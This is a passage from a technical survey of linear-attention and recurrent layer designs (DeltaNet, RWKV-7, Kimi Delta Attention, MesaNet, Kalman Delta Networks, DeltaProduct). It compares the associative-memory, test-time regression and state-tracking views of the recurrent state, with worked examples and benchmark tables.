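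When essays surround the needle and the value is a number, the order of the two models reverses. DeltaNet falls to 18.6% at 4,000 tokens, although it kept an item for twice that length in the repeated passage, so the item's age alone can't explain the failure. The more likely cause, which Yang and colleagues give, is that the essays fill the state with other associations and DeltaNet has no quick way to clear them. This fits the view of the state as a memory, since a memory with limited capacity should fail more often as a layer stores more in it.

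The values in the UUID test are harder to store. Gated DeltaNet scores higher than Mamba-2 at every length, which Yang and colleagues credit to the delta rule. But it scores only 27.6% at 4,000 tokens, not far above DeltaNet. On the test with numbers in essays, its score drops from 92.2% at 4,000 tokens to 29.6% at 8,000, which is longer than the sequences it was trained on. With both a gate and the delta rule, the state still fails, but at longer lengths.

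The differences are smaller on real text. Across six retrieval tasks, Gated DeltaNet averaged 30.6%, Mamba-2 29.8% and DeltaNet 26.2%, compared with 37.0% for a transformer. Yang and colleagues suspect that small models make many repetition errors on these tasks, which no update rule would prevent.

Perplexity on Wikipedia text supports the same conclusion. Adding the gate to DeltaNet lowered perplexity from 17.71 to 16.42, while Mamba-2, which has a gate but no delta rule, reached 16.56. For predicting ordinary text, clearing old content seems to help much more than correcting the value at one address. This fits poorly with the strongest form of the memory view, in which S is useful because its values are carefully replaced.

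### Clearing one address and writing to another

All the delta-rule layers described so far use the same key to erase and write for a given token. RWKV-7 computes one vector k and derives two keys from it. To get the removal key κ, it multiplies each channel of k by a trained constant and scales the result to unit length. To get the write key k′, it shrinks the channels of k by amounts that depend on a, a vector of erase strengths between 0 and 1. The layer reads the value S κ, subtracts it along a ⊙ κ, and adds the new value v under k′.

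It can therefore clear one address and write to another. In the released models, the trained constants range from about −5.3 to 9.4, so the removal key can point in quite a different direction from the write key. For example, if k = (0.6, 0.8) and the constants are 1 and −1, the removal key is (0.6, −0.8), and its dot product with k is −0.28.

If the erase strengths are 1 and the fading is negligible, the layer deletes everything that S holds under (0.6, −0.8). It removes 0.28², or about 8%, of an old value stored under (0.6, 0.8). It then adds the new value, so a read with k returns the new value plus 92% of the old one. At the write address, this update is almost the same as the additive rule.

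When a key recurs, DeltaNet at full write strength always replaces the old value with the new one. In RWKV-7, whether this happens depends on the trained constants. If they are all equal, κ is parallel to k and the layer works much like the delta rule. The more the constants differ, the more the directions of κ and k can diverge.

A separate removal key is compatible with the key-value reading, since a memory can delete one entry while it adds another. But a list of keys and values is no longer enough to describe what the layer did, because a value may vanish when a token writes somewhere else. RWKV-7 also has limited control over what it deletes, because the constants are fixed after training. In the example, every token that writes at (0.6, 0.8) also clears at (0.6, −0.8), whether or not the content there is out of date.

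Peng and colleagues wanted a transition matrix that could carry out computations on the state, such as copying part of it, as well as retain information. They also restricted RWKV-7's gates to values above 0.545 to make training more stable. Fading can therefore remove at most about 45% of a channel's content per token, so the content takes at least 8 tokens to fall below 1% of its original level. Gated DeltaNet can reach that level in a single token. Entries in RWKV-7's state stay in a stable range, whereas those in RWKV-6's can grow into the thousands.

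### Separate strengths for erasing and writing

Kimi Delta Attention, the layer in Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, is a more conservative design that gives Gated DeltaNet a separate forget gate for each key channel. As *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) describes, the layer first fades the channels, then reads the faded state with k, and finally writes the correction under the same k. Separate gates change the direction of the stored keys, so reading before fading would give a different correction. If the gates are equal, the update is the same as Gated DeltaNet's. In the paper's comparison of 350-million-parameter models, Kimi Delta Attention reached the lowest prediction error, while Gated DeltaNet trained fastest.

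In Kimi Delta Attention, a single number, β, controls both how much of the old value to remove and how much of the new one to store. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) replaces β with two vectors. The erase gate b weights the channels of the key used to read the old content, and the write gate w weights the channels of the new value. If all entries of b and w equal β, the layer reduces to Kimi Delta Attention.

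With b near 0 and w near 1, the layer adds a token's value to what is already stored. With b near 1 and w near 0, it deletes the old value and stores nothing new. A memory should arguably be able to do both, which is difficult when using a single β for erasing and writing. However, the erase gate can't target individual components of the old value, so the layer can't delete one half of a stored vector and keep the other.

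The erase gate also introduces a fault. The layer reads with b ⊙ k but subtracts along k, and when these directions differ, erasing can make the state larger. Take a state with a single row, S = (0.8, −0.6). It stores the value 1 under the key (0.8, −0.6) and returns 0 for k = (0.6, 0.8). A token now arrives with that k, an erase gate of (1, 0) and nothing to write. The layer reads with (0.6, 0), gets 0.48, and subtracts 0.48 along k:

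S = (0.512, −0.984)

S held nothing under k to erase, but a read with k now returns −0.48, and the length of S has grown from 1 to 1.11.

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Gated DeltaNet-2*, prove that such growth can continue without limit even if the layer never writes again. They also saw it when they trained models on texts of 64,000 tokens, where 3 of 8 pretraining runs failed because the numbers overflowed. They replayed one of the failed runs, keeping the writes of the first 64 tokens and setting all later ones to zero. The state kept growing, while the states of Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention faded as expected.

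The memory began to degrade before the overflow. In the failed run, the state's stable rank, which measures how many directions carry a matrix's size, fell quickly to about 1. With a rank of 1, every read returns a multiple of the same vector, whatever the query, so reads no longer distinguish between keys. The training loss was a poor warning sign, and even in a run that finished normally, one entry of the state had reached 3 × 10³⁶.

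Zhang and colleagues fix the layer by applying the erase gate equally to both sides, so that it subtracts along the same direction it reads along. Together with a change to the writing step, this raised the average score on a set of long-context tests by 6.8 points at 128,000 tokens. RWKV-7 has a milder form of the same mismatch, because it reads with κ and subtracts along a ⊙ κ. Peng and colleagues prove stability only for the case where a is constant across tokens.

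### A second address for erasing

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Erase-then-Delta Attention*, keep the delta rule and add another erasure before it. Their layer computes a unit-length erase address e and an erase strength γ from each token. It decays the state's channels, reads the state with e, removes a fraction γ of the value it reads, and then applies the usual delta-rule correction at the key k. If the erasure came last, it could damage the value the layer had just written.

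In the story where Anna moves from Paris to Rome, a layer of this kind could store Rome under the key for Anna's home and, at the same token, delete her Paris address stored under another key. Kimi Delta Attention could delete that address only at a later token with a suitable key, or let it fade. Unlike RWKV-7, this layer can pair the same write key with different erase directions at different tokens.

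In trained models, the erase direction e is not a copy of the key k. Across layers, the absolute cosine between them averaged about 0.105, where 1 would mean the same direction and two random directions in 128 dimensions would average about 0.07. But this nearly random angle is little evidence of whether the layer locates outdated content.

Li and colleagues also measured how the model divides its erasing among fading, correction at k and erasure at e. Judged by gate settings, each accounted for about a third. In heads that hardly fade, with average gates of 0.9 or more, the share of erasure at e rose to 69%, so the model relies on it most where old content would otherwise survive. However, these figures measure only how strongly the gates were set, and a strong setting removes nothing if the state is empty at that address.

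Li and colleagues also replaced e with other directions and measured how much the erasure changed what the current query reads. The learned address changed the read by 6.4% of its size, a random one by 14.3%, and the write key by 22.3%. They take this as a sign of controlled cleaning, but the measurement can't distinguish that from a layer that has learned to erase where S contains little.

Li and colleagues tested whether older values could be read back with the keys that had stored them. Kimi Delta Attention did better than the new layer on this test, even though the new layer had the higher average on their general benchmarks. This result is the clearest evidence that the new layer involves a tradeoff.

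## The view that the state is a model fitted to the context

The designers of the layers above mostly asked which associations a token should erase, keep or write. Other researchers start from a regression problem, treating the keys and values in a text as a small training set, with each key as an input and its value as the desired output. S holds the weights of a model that the layer fits to this set as it reads. An update rule is then a way of solving the regression, and some solve it better than others.

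In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) argue by analogy for treating the state as a model fitted to the context. When a language model is trained, gradient descent compresses an enormous training set into a fixed number of weights, which end up capturing structure in the data. A recurrent layer also has to compress a lot of text into a fixed number of entries, so Sun and colleagues use gradient descent to update its state. The layer does this for every text it processes, even after the model's ordinary training has ended, which is why they call the design test-time training (TTT).

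This gives two nested learning loops. The inner loop updates S as the layer reads a text, and the outer loop is the ordinary training of the slow weights. Because the slow weights produce the keys and values, the outer loop also determines which regression problem the inner loop solves.

### Update rules as gradient steps

For a single pair, the squared error of the fit is

L(S) = ½‖S k − v‖²

Its gradient, which gives the effect of each entry of S on the error, is (S k − v)kᵀ. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a step size β:

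S ← S − β(S k − v)kᵀ = S + β(v − S k)kᵀ

This is the delta rule, with the write strength as the step size.

The additive write follows from a different loss, −⟨v, S k⟩, the negative dot product of the value and the read. Its gradient is −v kᵀ, so a step of size 1 adds v kᵀ to S. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *MesaNet* that this loss is the energy function of a Hopfield network. It has no minimum, because a larger read in the direction of v always lowers it. This is why writing the same pair twice doubles the additive read. The squared error penalises a read that overshoots v.

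The additive write can also come from the squared error. Suppose the layer starts with S = 0 and computes the gradient for every pair at that point. Each S k is then zero, the gradients sum to −Σ v kᵀ, and one step of size 1 produces the state of linear attention. So the same formula can equally be described as one step on the squared error or many steps on another loss.

*Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) extends this view to most layers. It describes each layer by how it weights each key-value pair, what kind of function it fits, and how it computes the fit. Forget gates give older pairs less weight, or equivalently penalise a large S. Gated DeltaNet performs gradient descent on the squared error with such a penalty, once the values are rescaled. If keys and queries have unit length, softmax attention is also covered, as a classical estimator that keeps all the data and averages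 the values, giving more weight to those whose keys are closer to the query.

### The exact fit in the two-pair example

The two-pair example had keys k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) with values (1, 0) and (0, 1). The least-squares fit is the matrix that minimises the total squared error over all pairs:

S = C G⁻¹, with C = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ and G = Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ

C is the state that additive writing produces, and G records how the keys overlap. In the example,

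C = [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]], G = [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]]

S = C G⁻¹ = [[1, −0.75], [0, 1.25]]

The delta rule would approach this matrix if the text kept repeating the two pairs, so its error on the older pair came from processing each pair only once, not from a lack of capacity.

Linear attention in effect treats G as the identity matrix. Wang and colleagues show that this is optimal only when the keys are unit vectors at right angles to each other. But the additive state can still give exact answers if the layer also keeps G and reads with G⁻¹k₁ = (1, −0.75) instead of k₁. This query is at right angles to k₂, so the second pair no longer interferes, and C returns (1, 0).

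The delta rule computed the right correction, (−0.6, 1), for the second pair, but wrote it along k₂, which overlaps with k₁. Writing it along (0, 1.25) instead leaves the first pair unchanged and produces the exact fit. Adjusting a gradient step for the shape of the loss in this way is called preconditioning. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (Tumma, Loo and Rus, 2026) proves that with exact preconditioning, linear attention and DeltaNet always give the same outputs.

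### Designs that solve the regression better

An exact write needs the inverse of G at every token, and each inverse depends on the previous one, so training would have to process texts one token at a time. The same problem once kept DeltaNet models small. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact update, but for a matrix that passes from layer to layer within one token, where the computation has to run in order anyway. Designs that pass a state from token to token need an update that is easier to run in parallel.

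MesaNet applies the correction to the query. Each head stores C and G, applies forget gates to both, and solves for G⁻¹q at every token, after adding a small fixed matrix to G to keep the problem numerically stable. It solves this with conjugate gradients, an iterative method. With zero steps, the layer is the same as gated linear attention. The main experiments use 30 steps, which takes roughly 30 times as much arithmetic as gated linear attention.

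Tumma and colleagues apply the correction when writing to the state, using only the diagonal of G, which has one number per key channel. The more heavily earlier keys used a channel, the weaker the write to it. This would be exact in the two-pair example, where k₁ lies along a single channel, but it is only approximate for most keys. In a trained DeltaNet, they found that the main directions of G line up fairly well with the channels, which makes the approximation more reasonable. They also limit the adjustment to a narrow range for stability, which moves the trained layer further from an exact solver. The layer trains about 10% slower than the same layer without preconditioning.

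Bui, Huang and Ying (2026), in *Kalman Delta Networks*, start from the Kalman filter, a method from 1960 for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. They treat S as an estimate of a key-to-value map that drifts over time, and each token's value as a noisy measurement of that map. Alongside S, the layer tracks a matrix P, which records how uncertain the estimate is in each key direction. It multiplies the usual correction, v − S k, not by βkᵀ but by the transpose of

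κ = P k / (r + kᵀP k)

where r is the amount of noise the layer expects in the current value. Uncertain directions get strong writes and well-supported ones get weak writes. If P starts as the identity, r stays at 1 and the map doesn't drift, repeated writes under one key have strengths of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. DeltaNet keeps no such record of how much evidence a stored value has.

Tracking the full matrix P again takes too much computation, so the main version, Diagonal KDN, tracks one uncertainty per key channel. A key with 128 components of similar size adds only a little evidence to each channel, so the uncertainty would stay too high for a key the layer had already processed. Bui and colleagues compensate by multiplying the recorded evidence by a factor that defaults to the number of key channels.

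Another option is to take several gradient steps per token. Repeating a step with the same pair is equivalent to taking one step with a different β (two steps at β = 0.5 equal one at β = 0.75), so Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaProduct*, compute a separate key and value for each step. They tested the layer on a task in which each token reorders three items and the model must track their order. One layer learned the task with two steps per token, but the model needed three layers with one step. This gain is weak evidence for the regression view, because the task requires transforming the state and the extra steps fit extra pairs instead of fitting the same pairs more closely.

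All of these states are linear functions of the query. *Gated KalmaNet* (2025), which describes another layer based on regression over the whole past, acknowledges that its solution is optimal only among linear ones. Sun and colleagues replaced the matrix with a two-layer neural network whose weights the inner loop updates. With the same amount of computation, this version predicted text better than their linear one in long contexts and worse in short ones. They suggest that short contexts leave the larger capacity unused. A read from such a network is no longer a weighted sum of stored values, so the formulas of the memory view don't apply, but the regression view still applies unchanged.

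### Where the two views disagree

The formulas for linear layers are the same under both views, and Wang and colleagues themselves call the fitted function an associative memory. The views differ when a query matches no stored key or when one key has been paired with several values.

The fitted matrix in the example returns (−0.75, 1.25) for the query (0, 1), although no token wrote anything under that key. This output is a side effect of overlapping keys if S is a list of pairs, but if S is a fitted function, it is a prediction for a new input, which is what regression is usually used for.

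Wang and colleagues tested this use with layers that had no trained parameters. They generated sequences of 256 vectors, each a slightly shrunken and noisy copy of the one before, and had the layers predict the direction of the next vector. Every query was new, so the layers could not look up a stored answer. Linear attention did worst because it ignores correlations between the components of the keys. The exact solver counted all pairs equally, so it kept making large errors after the process changed at 64 steps, while softmax attention adapted quickly. An exact solution is therefore useful only if the layer also gives the right weight to each part of the past.

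The difference matters more when keys repeat. In the example, a third token wrote (0, 2) under k₁, and the delta rule at full strength then returned (0, 2). The least-squares fit to all three pairs returns (0.5, 1), the average of the old and new values. It treats the two values as noisy observations of one answer, whereas a memory should treat the second as an update. In the story about Anna, an exact solver without forgetting would return a blend of Paris and Rome. A Kalman layer with the settings above would update even less, giving the first mention of Rome a weight of 1/22 after twenty mentions of Paris.

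Forget gates and expected drift let these layers favour recent values. With a gate of 0.1 at the third token, the exact solver would return about (0.09, 1.82) for k₁. It would still return exactly (0, 1) for k₂, because the gate reduces an old pair's weight in the fit without shrinking its value. In Mamba-2, the same gate would shrink the stored value.

The views also call for different ways of interpreting a state. Different lists of pairs can produce the same S, and therefore the same function from queries to outputs. A researcher who treats S as a fitted model would describe how its output varies with the query, for instance which query directions produce large outputs and which produce almost none.

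### Whether a better fit gives a better model

If S is useful because it fits the context, solving the regression more accurately should improve the model. The table compares layers with and without a change to how they solve the regression. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and the multi-key needle test hides several pairs in the text instead of one. The experiments used different training data, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable.

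| Change | Baseline | Measure | Baseline result | Result with change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gradient step every 16 tokens (125M) | one step for the whole text | perplexity | 14.05 | 12.35 |
| Preconditioning (1B) | Kimi Delta Attention | LAMBADA perplexity | 14.52 | 11.86 |
| Preconditioning (1B) | Kimi Delta Attention | WikiText perplexity | 17.95 | 17.82 |
| Exact solver, MesaNet (1B) | Gated DeltaNet | WikiText perplexity | 11.58 | 11.49 |
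| Exact solver, MesaNet (1B) | Gated DeltaNet | recall from documents | 39.5% | 41.8% |
| Tracked uncertainty, Diagonal KDN (1.3B) | Kimi Delta Attention | WikiText perplexity | 15.40 | 15.04 |
| Tracked uncertainty, Diagonal KDN (1.3B) | Kimi Delta Attention | multi-key needle test, 1K tokens | 47.4% | 62.2% |

Every change helped, but the three improvements on WikiText are under 3%. The largest improvement in perplexity on ordinary text came from taking a step every 16 tokens instead of one for the whole text, which is roughly the move from linear attention to the delta rule. Solving the regression more precisely after that seems to help much less. Tracking uncertainty doesn't always help. A simpler Kalman layer with one uncertainty per head scored 41.6% on the same needle test, below Kimi Delta Attention.

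The recall result for MesaNet also shows that imprecise solving accounts for only a small part of the weakness of recurrent layers. A transformer scored 52.3% on those tasks, so the nearly exact solver closed less than a fifth of the gap. Most of the remainder must come from something else, such as the limits of a linear state of fixed size or the keys and values that the model learned to produce.

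These comparisons are indirect, because a model trained with a different solver also learns different keys and values. Von Oswald and colleagues ran a more direct test by keeping a trained MesaNet's weights fixed and reducing the number of solver steps. Predictions got worse, especially late in the text. When they instead stopped the solver once it reached a set accuracy, an average of about 9 steps did as well as 30. So this model depends on a good inner solution, although some of the decline may arise because training always used 30 steps.

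Sun and colleagues measured the inner error in a small trained model. A gradient step reduced the error on the current token, and the error fell further as the text went on, but it never reached zero. The outer loop does not directly reward a low inner error. A layer that produced a value of zero for every token would fit its context perfectly with S = 0 but would be useless for prediction. A better fit should therefore help only if the outer loop has learned a regression problem whose solution is useful. In some experiments, a better fit made the model worse.

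## The views that the state is not a store of associations

*Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on layers whose state is a small network trained on the context's key-value pairs. It concludes that these layers neither memorise nor retrieve the pairs, and it describes the inner loop that trains the network as a learned way of mixing queries, keys and values. Other researchers, who work on tasks such as tracking a ball under shuffled cups, treat the state S as the running result of a computation. On both views, S is not mainly a collection of values to be looked up by key.

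### Tests of storage and retrieval

Liu and colleagues worked with two published designs, LaCT and the image classifier ViTTT. LaCT's state is a gated network with three weight matrices. They used LaCT in a 760-million-parameter language model and in a smaller model that renders a scene from new viewpoints. Both designs update their state with the dot-product loss −⟨v, f(k)⟩, where f is the inner network. When f is a single matrix, this loss produces the additive write.

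Liu and colleagues ran extra gradient steps at each update in trained models. The inner loss fell, but predictions got steadily worse for both text and images. If the inner loop stores associations, storing them better should improve predictions.

This result is weaker evidence against the memory view than it may seem, because the dot-product loss doesn't measure how accurate a read is. In the two-pair example, the correct read for k₁ was (1, 0) and the additive state returned (1, 0.6), but both have a loss of −1. A read of (2, 5) would have a loss of −2, which is better than the loss for the correct read. LaCT rescales its weights after each update, so its reads can't keep growing, but errors at right angles to v still don't affect the loss.

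Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to a mismatch between training and use, since the rest of the model had adapted to a particular number of steps. The same mismatch would affect a memory. In DeltaNet, for instance, an extra step would erase more of each old value than usual.

Liu and colleagues replaced gradient descent in the inner loop with gradient ascent, so each update worsened the fit to the current pair. They trained these models from scratch, allowing the other weights to adapt. In another test, each token read the state with its own key instead of a separate query.

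| Version | Text, perplexity (lower is better) | New viewpoints, dB (higher is better) | Image classification, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Key in place of query | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

Neither change did much harm, and both slightly improved the language model. Liu and colleagues infer from the last row that the query doesn't retrieve anything. However, a token that reads an additive state with its own key still retrieves the values that earlier tokens stored under similar keys, along with its own value. This is associative retrieval, so the experiment shows only that these models can work without separate queries.

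Liu and colleagues ran this test only on LaCT and ViTTT. It would be more informative on DeltaNet, where at β = 1 each read would return only the current token's own value and no information about earlier tokens. If a retrained DeltaNet with strong writes did equally well this way, it would be hard to argue that its reads retrieve stored values.

Liu and colleagues also compared the queries and keys of a LaCT model trained on the viewpoint task, using t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional vectors as points on a plane. In every layer, the queries and keys formed clearly different clouds of points. They argue that a network fitted to keys can't produce reliable outputs for queries so unlike those keys.

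This objection is fair for a nonlinear inner network but weaker for a single matrix. The best query for an additive state isn't always the key. In the two-pair example, the query (1, −0.75) retrieved v₁ exactly, but the key (1, 0) did not. t-SNE also shows which vectors are close neighbours, while a linear read depends on dot products, which can be large between vectors in separate clusters.

### Rewriting the inner loop as linear attention

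Liu and colleagues offer a theorem to explain these results. It covers any inner network whose last layer is linear and has no bias term, including networks with many layers before it. Such a network has the form

f(x) = S φ(x)

where S is the last layer's matrix and φ stands for all the layers before it. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss L with respect to S is the outer product (∂L/∂f) φ(k)ᵀ. A gradient step of size η therefore adds another outer product, g φ(k)ᵀ, with g = −η ∂L/∂f. After t tokens, the output is

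yₜ = (S₀ + Σᵢ gᵢ φᵢ(kᵢ)ᵀ) φₜ₊₁(qₜ)

This has the form of linear attention, with g in place of the value, φ(k) in place of the key and φ(q) in place of the query. φ has subscripts because the inner loop also changes the earlier layers, so the same vector gives different results at different tokens. gᵢ is ηvᵢ under the dot-product loss and η(vᵢ − f(kᵢ)) under the squared error. Momentum, which lets each gradient influence later steps, only rescales gᵢ.

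In this form, gradient ascent reverses the sign of every gᵢ, and the rest of the model can learn to compensate. Extra steps at inference produce a mixing operation that the model wasn't trained with. Using the key as the query doesn't make the two identical, because the key passes through φ before the update and the query passes through it afterwards. This last explanation requires the update to change φ, so it doesn't apply to a layer like DeltaNet, whose state is only a matrix.

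The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show whether the layer is a memory. The memory view began with the linear attention formula, and the outer products in the sum are what Kohonen's 1972 matrix stored. For DeltaNet, φ leaves its input unchanged, and the theorem gives the same sum of corrections Σ uᵢkᵢᵀ that Yang and colleagues used for parallel training. Liu and colleagues' claim that the layer mixes instead of remembering therefore depends on their experiments.

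Their simplification of LaCT gives stronger evidence against the idea that these layers work by fitting the context well. They removed one component at a time. Updating only the last layer improved the language model's perplexity from 16.43 to 15.93. Perplexity was still 15.97 after they also removed the weight rescaling, the earlier layers, the learned step sizes and the momentum. It rose clearly, to 16.80, only when they removed the last component, a step that evens out the gradient's strength across directions. The resulting model was plain linear attention with a trained starting matrix.

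Plain linear attention came within 0.4 of the original design, which had a much more elaborate learner. This result weakens the case that the learner's extra components work by improving memorisation, as their designers intended.

### What gradient ascent can show

*Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (Hu, 2026) explains how a model trained with ascent could store just as much as one trained with descent. Under additive writing, ascent subtracts v kᵀ where descent adds it. The two pairs from the running example would give S = [[−1, 0], [−0.6, −0.8]], and a read with k₁ would return (−1, −0.6). The layer then multiplies this read by a trained output matrix, P. If training has also reversed the sign of P, the final output is the same as in the descent model.

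Hu proves that gradient ascent and descent can also produce the same outputs with larger inner networks under the dot-product loss. One network starts with last layer S₀, earlier weights Θ and output matrix P, and uses ascent. The other starts with −S₀, the same Θ and −P, and uses descent. The gradient for the last layer, −v φ(k)ᵀ, doesn't depend on S, so the two last layers remain negatives of each other. The gradient for Θ changes sign when S does, and the switch from ascent to descent changes it back, so Θ gets the same updates in both networks. The outputs are equal because the opposite signs of the last layers and output matrices cancel.

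The proof requires that the last layer have no bias and that any further operation on the gradients preserve the symmetry. Where these conditions hold, the two models may be doing the same computation if they perform equally well after retraining, so equal performance can't show that memory is absent. Hu notes that the result doesn't guarantee that separately trained models will find mirrored solutions, or address the test with keys in place of queries.

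The symmetry breaks down under the squared error, the loss that gives the delta rule. Ascent on that loss gives

S ← S − β(v − S k)kᵀ

Suppose a layer with an empty state and β = 1 writes vectors p, r and w, for Paris, Rome and a third city, under the same key. The read after each write is −p, then −2p − r, then −4p − 2r − w. Reversing the sign of the final output gives 4p + 2r + w, in which the first city has the largest weight, whereas the ordinary delta rule would return w alone. A different output matrix can't fix this, because all three vectors are in the same space and the layer has already added them together.

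Equal performance under ascent would therefore be much stronger evidence in DeltaNet than it is in LaCT or ViTTT, which lack the error term. Hu ran a small experiment of this kind with a squared-error layer that had to classify a new example after seeing twelve labelled ones from eight classes. Trained from scratch with descent, the layer reached 79.47% accuracy, averaged over three runs, and with ascent it reached 70.38%.

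The direction of the update therefore mattered, although the ascent model was still far above the 12.5% expected from guessing. The task may have been too short for the growth of old content to do more damage, since a step size of 0.35 multiplies that content by only 1.35 per write. Hu also reversed the sign in a trained language model without retraining it, which ruined its predictions, but that model had not been trained with the reversed sign. It is unknown whether a large DeltaNet could learn to work with ascent. Until someone tries it, Liu and colleagues' experiments are mostly evidence against treating additive layers as careful learners, and they provide little evidence about the delta-rule layers in the Qwen and Kimi models.

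### A result that no token wrote

When Anna moves to Rome, her new city appears in the text and a layer can store it. But if Anna lives in Paris, Ben lives in Oslo, and they swap flats, then Anna lives in Oslo even though she and that city were never paired in the text. Following such changes is called state tracking. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* describes it as maintaining a hidden symbolic state that each input changes by a rule.

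The order of the changes often matters. In that 2026 paper, the smallest permutation task where it matters is reordering three items.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts such problems by the kinds of updates they allow. In the easiest class, no update overwrites an earlier one. The next class allows updates that set a variable to a stated value, such as Anna's move to Rome. In harder classes, the new state can depend on the old one, as in the swap. A key-value memory with overwriting suits the first two classes, but a swap requires the layer to transform what it already holds.

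The delta rule can do this if β may exceed 1. With a value of zero, the update reduces to

S ← S(I − βkkᵀ)

Setting β = 2 reverses the sign of the content along k, whereas β = 1 erases it. Everything perpendicular to k stays the same, so the operation is a reflection across the hyperplane perpendicular to k.

Suppose that the key for Anna's home is (1, 0) and the key for Ben's is (0, 1), so that the two columns of S are the vectors p for Paris and o for Oslo. The token for the swap produces k = (1, −1)/√2, a value of zero and β = 2. The transition matrix is then

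I − 2kkᵀ = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]

which exchanges the two columns. A read with Anna's key now returns o, although no token wrote o under that key. At β = 1, the same token would turn both columns into (p + o)/2, and the layer could no longer tell who lives where.

### Parity

The simplest state-tracking task is parity, in which the model reads a string of 0s and 1s and must report whether the number of 1s so far is odd. A start token writes a vector c under a key k. Each 0 uses β = 0 and changes nothing, while each 1 uses the key k, a value of zero and β = 2, which reverses the sign of the vector stored under k. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1, reading with k after each digit returns −c, −c, c and −c. The state returns −c whenever the number of 1s is odd, although no token wrote −c.

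In another version, S starts empty and each 1 writes the value 0.5 at β = 2. Each write replaces the old content x with 1 − x, so reads alternate between 1 and 0. Tokens only ever write 0.5, and no read returns it.

With β between 0 and 1, neither version works. If every 1 produces the same key, value and write strength, the content along k after n of them is

v + (1 − β)ⁿ(x₀ − v)

where x₀ is the starting content. This moves steadily towards v or stays where it is, so after enough 1s the state no longer distinguishes odd from even at the computer's precision. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, prove that the limitation holds for any fixed number of such layers if the text can be arbitrarily long. An additive layer could count the 1s instead, but the count would grow without limit, and later layers would have to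 work out whether it was odd.

Grazzi and colleagues doubled the range of β, which requires no extra computation. They trained models on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 256. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect accuracy, DeltaNet's best score rose from 0.017 to 1.000, while a transformer scored 0.022.

### Tracking permutations

A model needs only one sign to track parity. In harder tests, each token permutes several items and the model must report the resulting order. Grazzi and colleagues found that when each token swapped two of five items, a single DeltaNet layer with the wider range learned the task completely, while five layers with the standard range barely worked on sequences longer than those in training.

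A token that moves more than two items requires more than one reflection. DeltaProduct can combine several reflections because it makes several corrections per token. Siems and colleagues trained it on sequences of up to 128 permutations and tested it on up to 512. With four corrections per token, one layer handled all 120 orders of five items. Without the wider range of β, no version learned even the training sequences.

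Tracking the order of four items took only two corrections per token, although a swap-by-swap solution can need three. Each of a cube's 24 rotations rearranges its four long diagonals differently, matching the 24 possible orders of four items. Two reflections make a rotation, so a layer can use two corrections per token to track the order as the orientation of a cube. Siems and colleagues found signs of this solution in a trained head, where both write strengths were close to 2 for all 24 permutations and three directions accounted for more than 95% of the variation in the keys.

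This is unusually direct evidence that a trained layer computes with its state, because the researchers predicted the mechanism before finding it. It also suggests that the state does not have to store each item in a separate place.

In *Complex KDA*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) obtain a rotation from a single correction. They let the channel gates of Kimi Delta Attention range from −1 to 1 and β from 0 to 2. A gate of −1 reflects one channel, the delta rule supplies a second reflection, and the two together make a rotation. One layer tracked three items well beyond the training length, and four items less reliably at long lengths. With only one of the two ranges extended, it did little better on long sequences of three items than a model that tracks only parity. The successful head had again learned a β near 2, with gates close to −1 or 1.

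*Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (Fujii and Yamakita, 2026) compares how well several designs track swaps of neighbouring items among five. Mamba-3, a successor to Mamba-2, has transitions that give the same result in any order, so they can't represent a sequence of swaps by themselves. Fujii and Yamakita added a reflection to the model. The table gives the accuracy of the final answer after training on sequences of up to 64 swaps.

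| Layer | 64 swaps | 128 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3, one block | 0.78% | 0.91% |
| Mamba-3, four blocks | 52.86% | 2.28% |
| Mamba-3 with a reflection, one block | 100.00% | 99.61% |
| DeltaProduct, two corrections | 100.00% | 99.28% |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 | 100.00% | 100.00% |

Another experiment tested models on a shell game with five cups. The model receives the ball's position only at the start, then the cups' coordinates as they move, and must identify the right cup at the end. With irregular timing and up to 16 swaps in training, Mamba-3 with a reflection succeeded in 87.83% of games with 128 swaps. DeltaProduct fell to 21.81% and Gated DeltaNet to 23.70%, about as good as always choosing the same cup. A layer that can represent a computation therefore doesn't always learn a version that stays accurate over long sequences.

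### Whether the writes matter

In the parity example, tokens after the first write a value of zero, so they change the state only through the transition matrix. Howe (2026), in *The Automaton Underneath*, tested whether trained models work this way. Each model's state was a vector, and each token changed it by applying a fixed number of reflections and adding a term. Howe trained the models on sequences of 32 tokens and tested them on sequences of 512.

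With the added term, models that tracked one of five shuffled items were perfect at 32 tokens but had a median accuracy of 0.20 at 512. When Howe trained the same design without the term, the median at 512 tokens was 1.00. Setting the term to zero in the models already trained with it raised their median from 0.20 to 0.99 without further training, so these models had learned the correct computation but their own writes disrupted it.

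Howe suggests that only the added term can make the model's predictions more confident, because reflections can't change the length of the state vector. Training rewards confidence and so enlarges the term, which does no harm at the training length but pushes the state away from where it should be in longer sequences. The result has exceptions. For example, even models without the term usually failed at 512 tokens on addition modulo 3.

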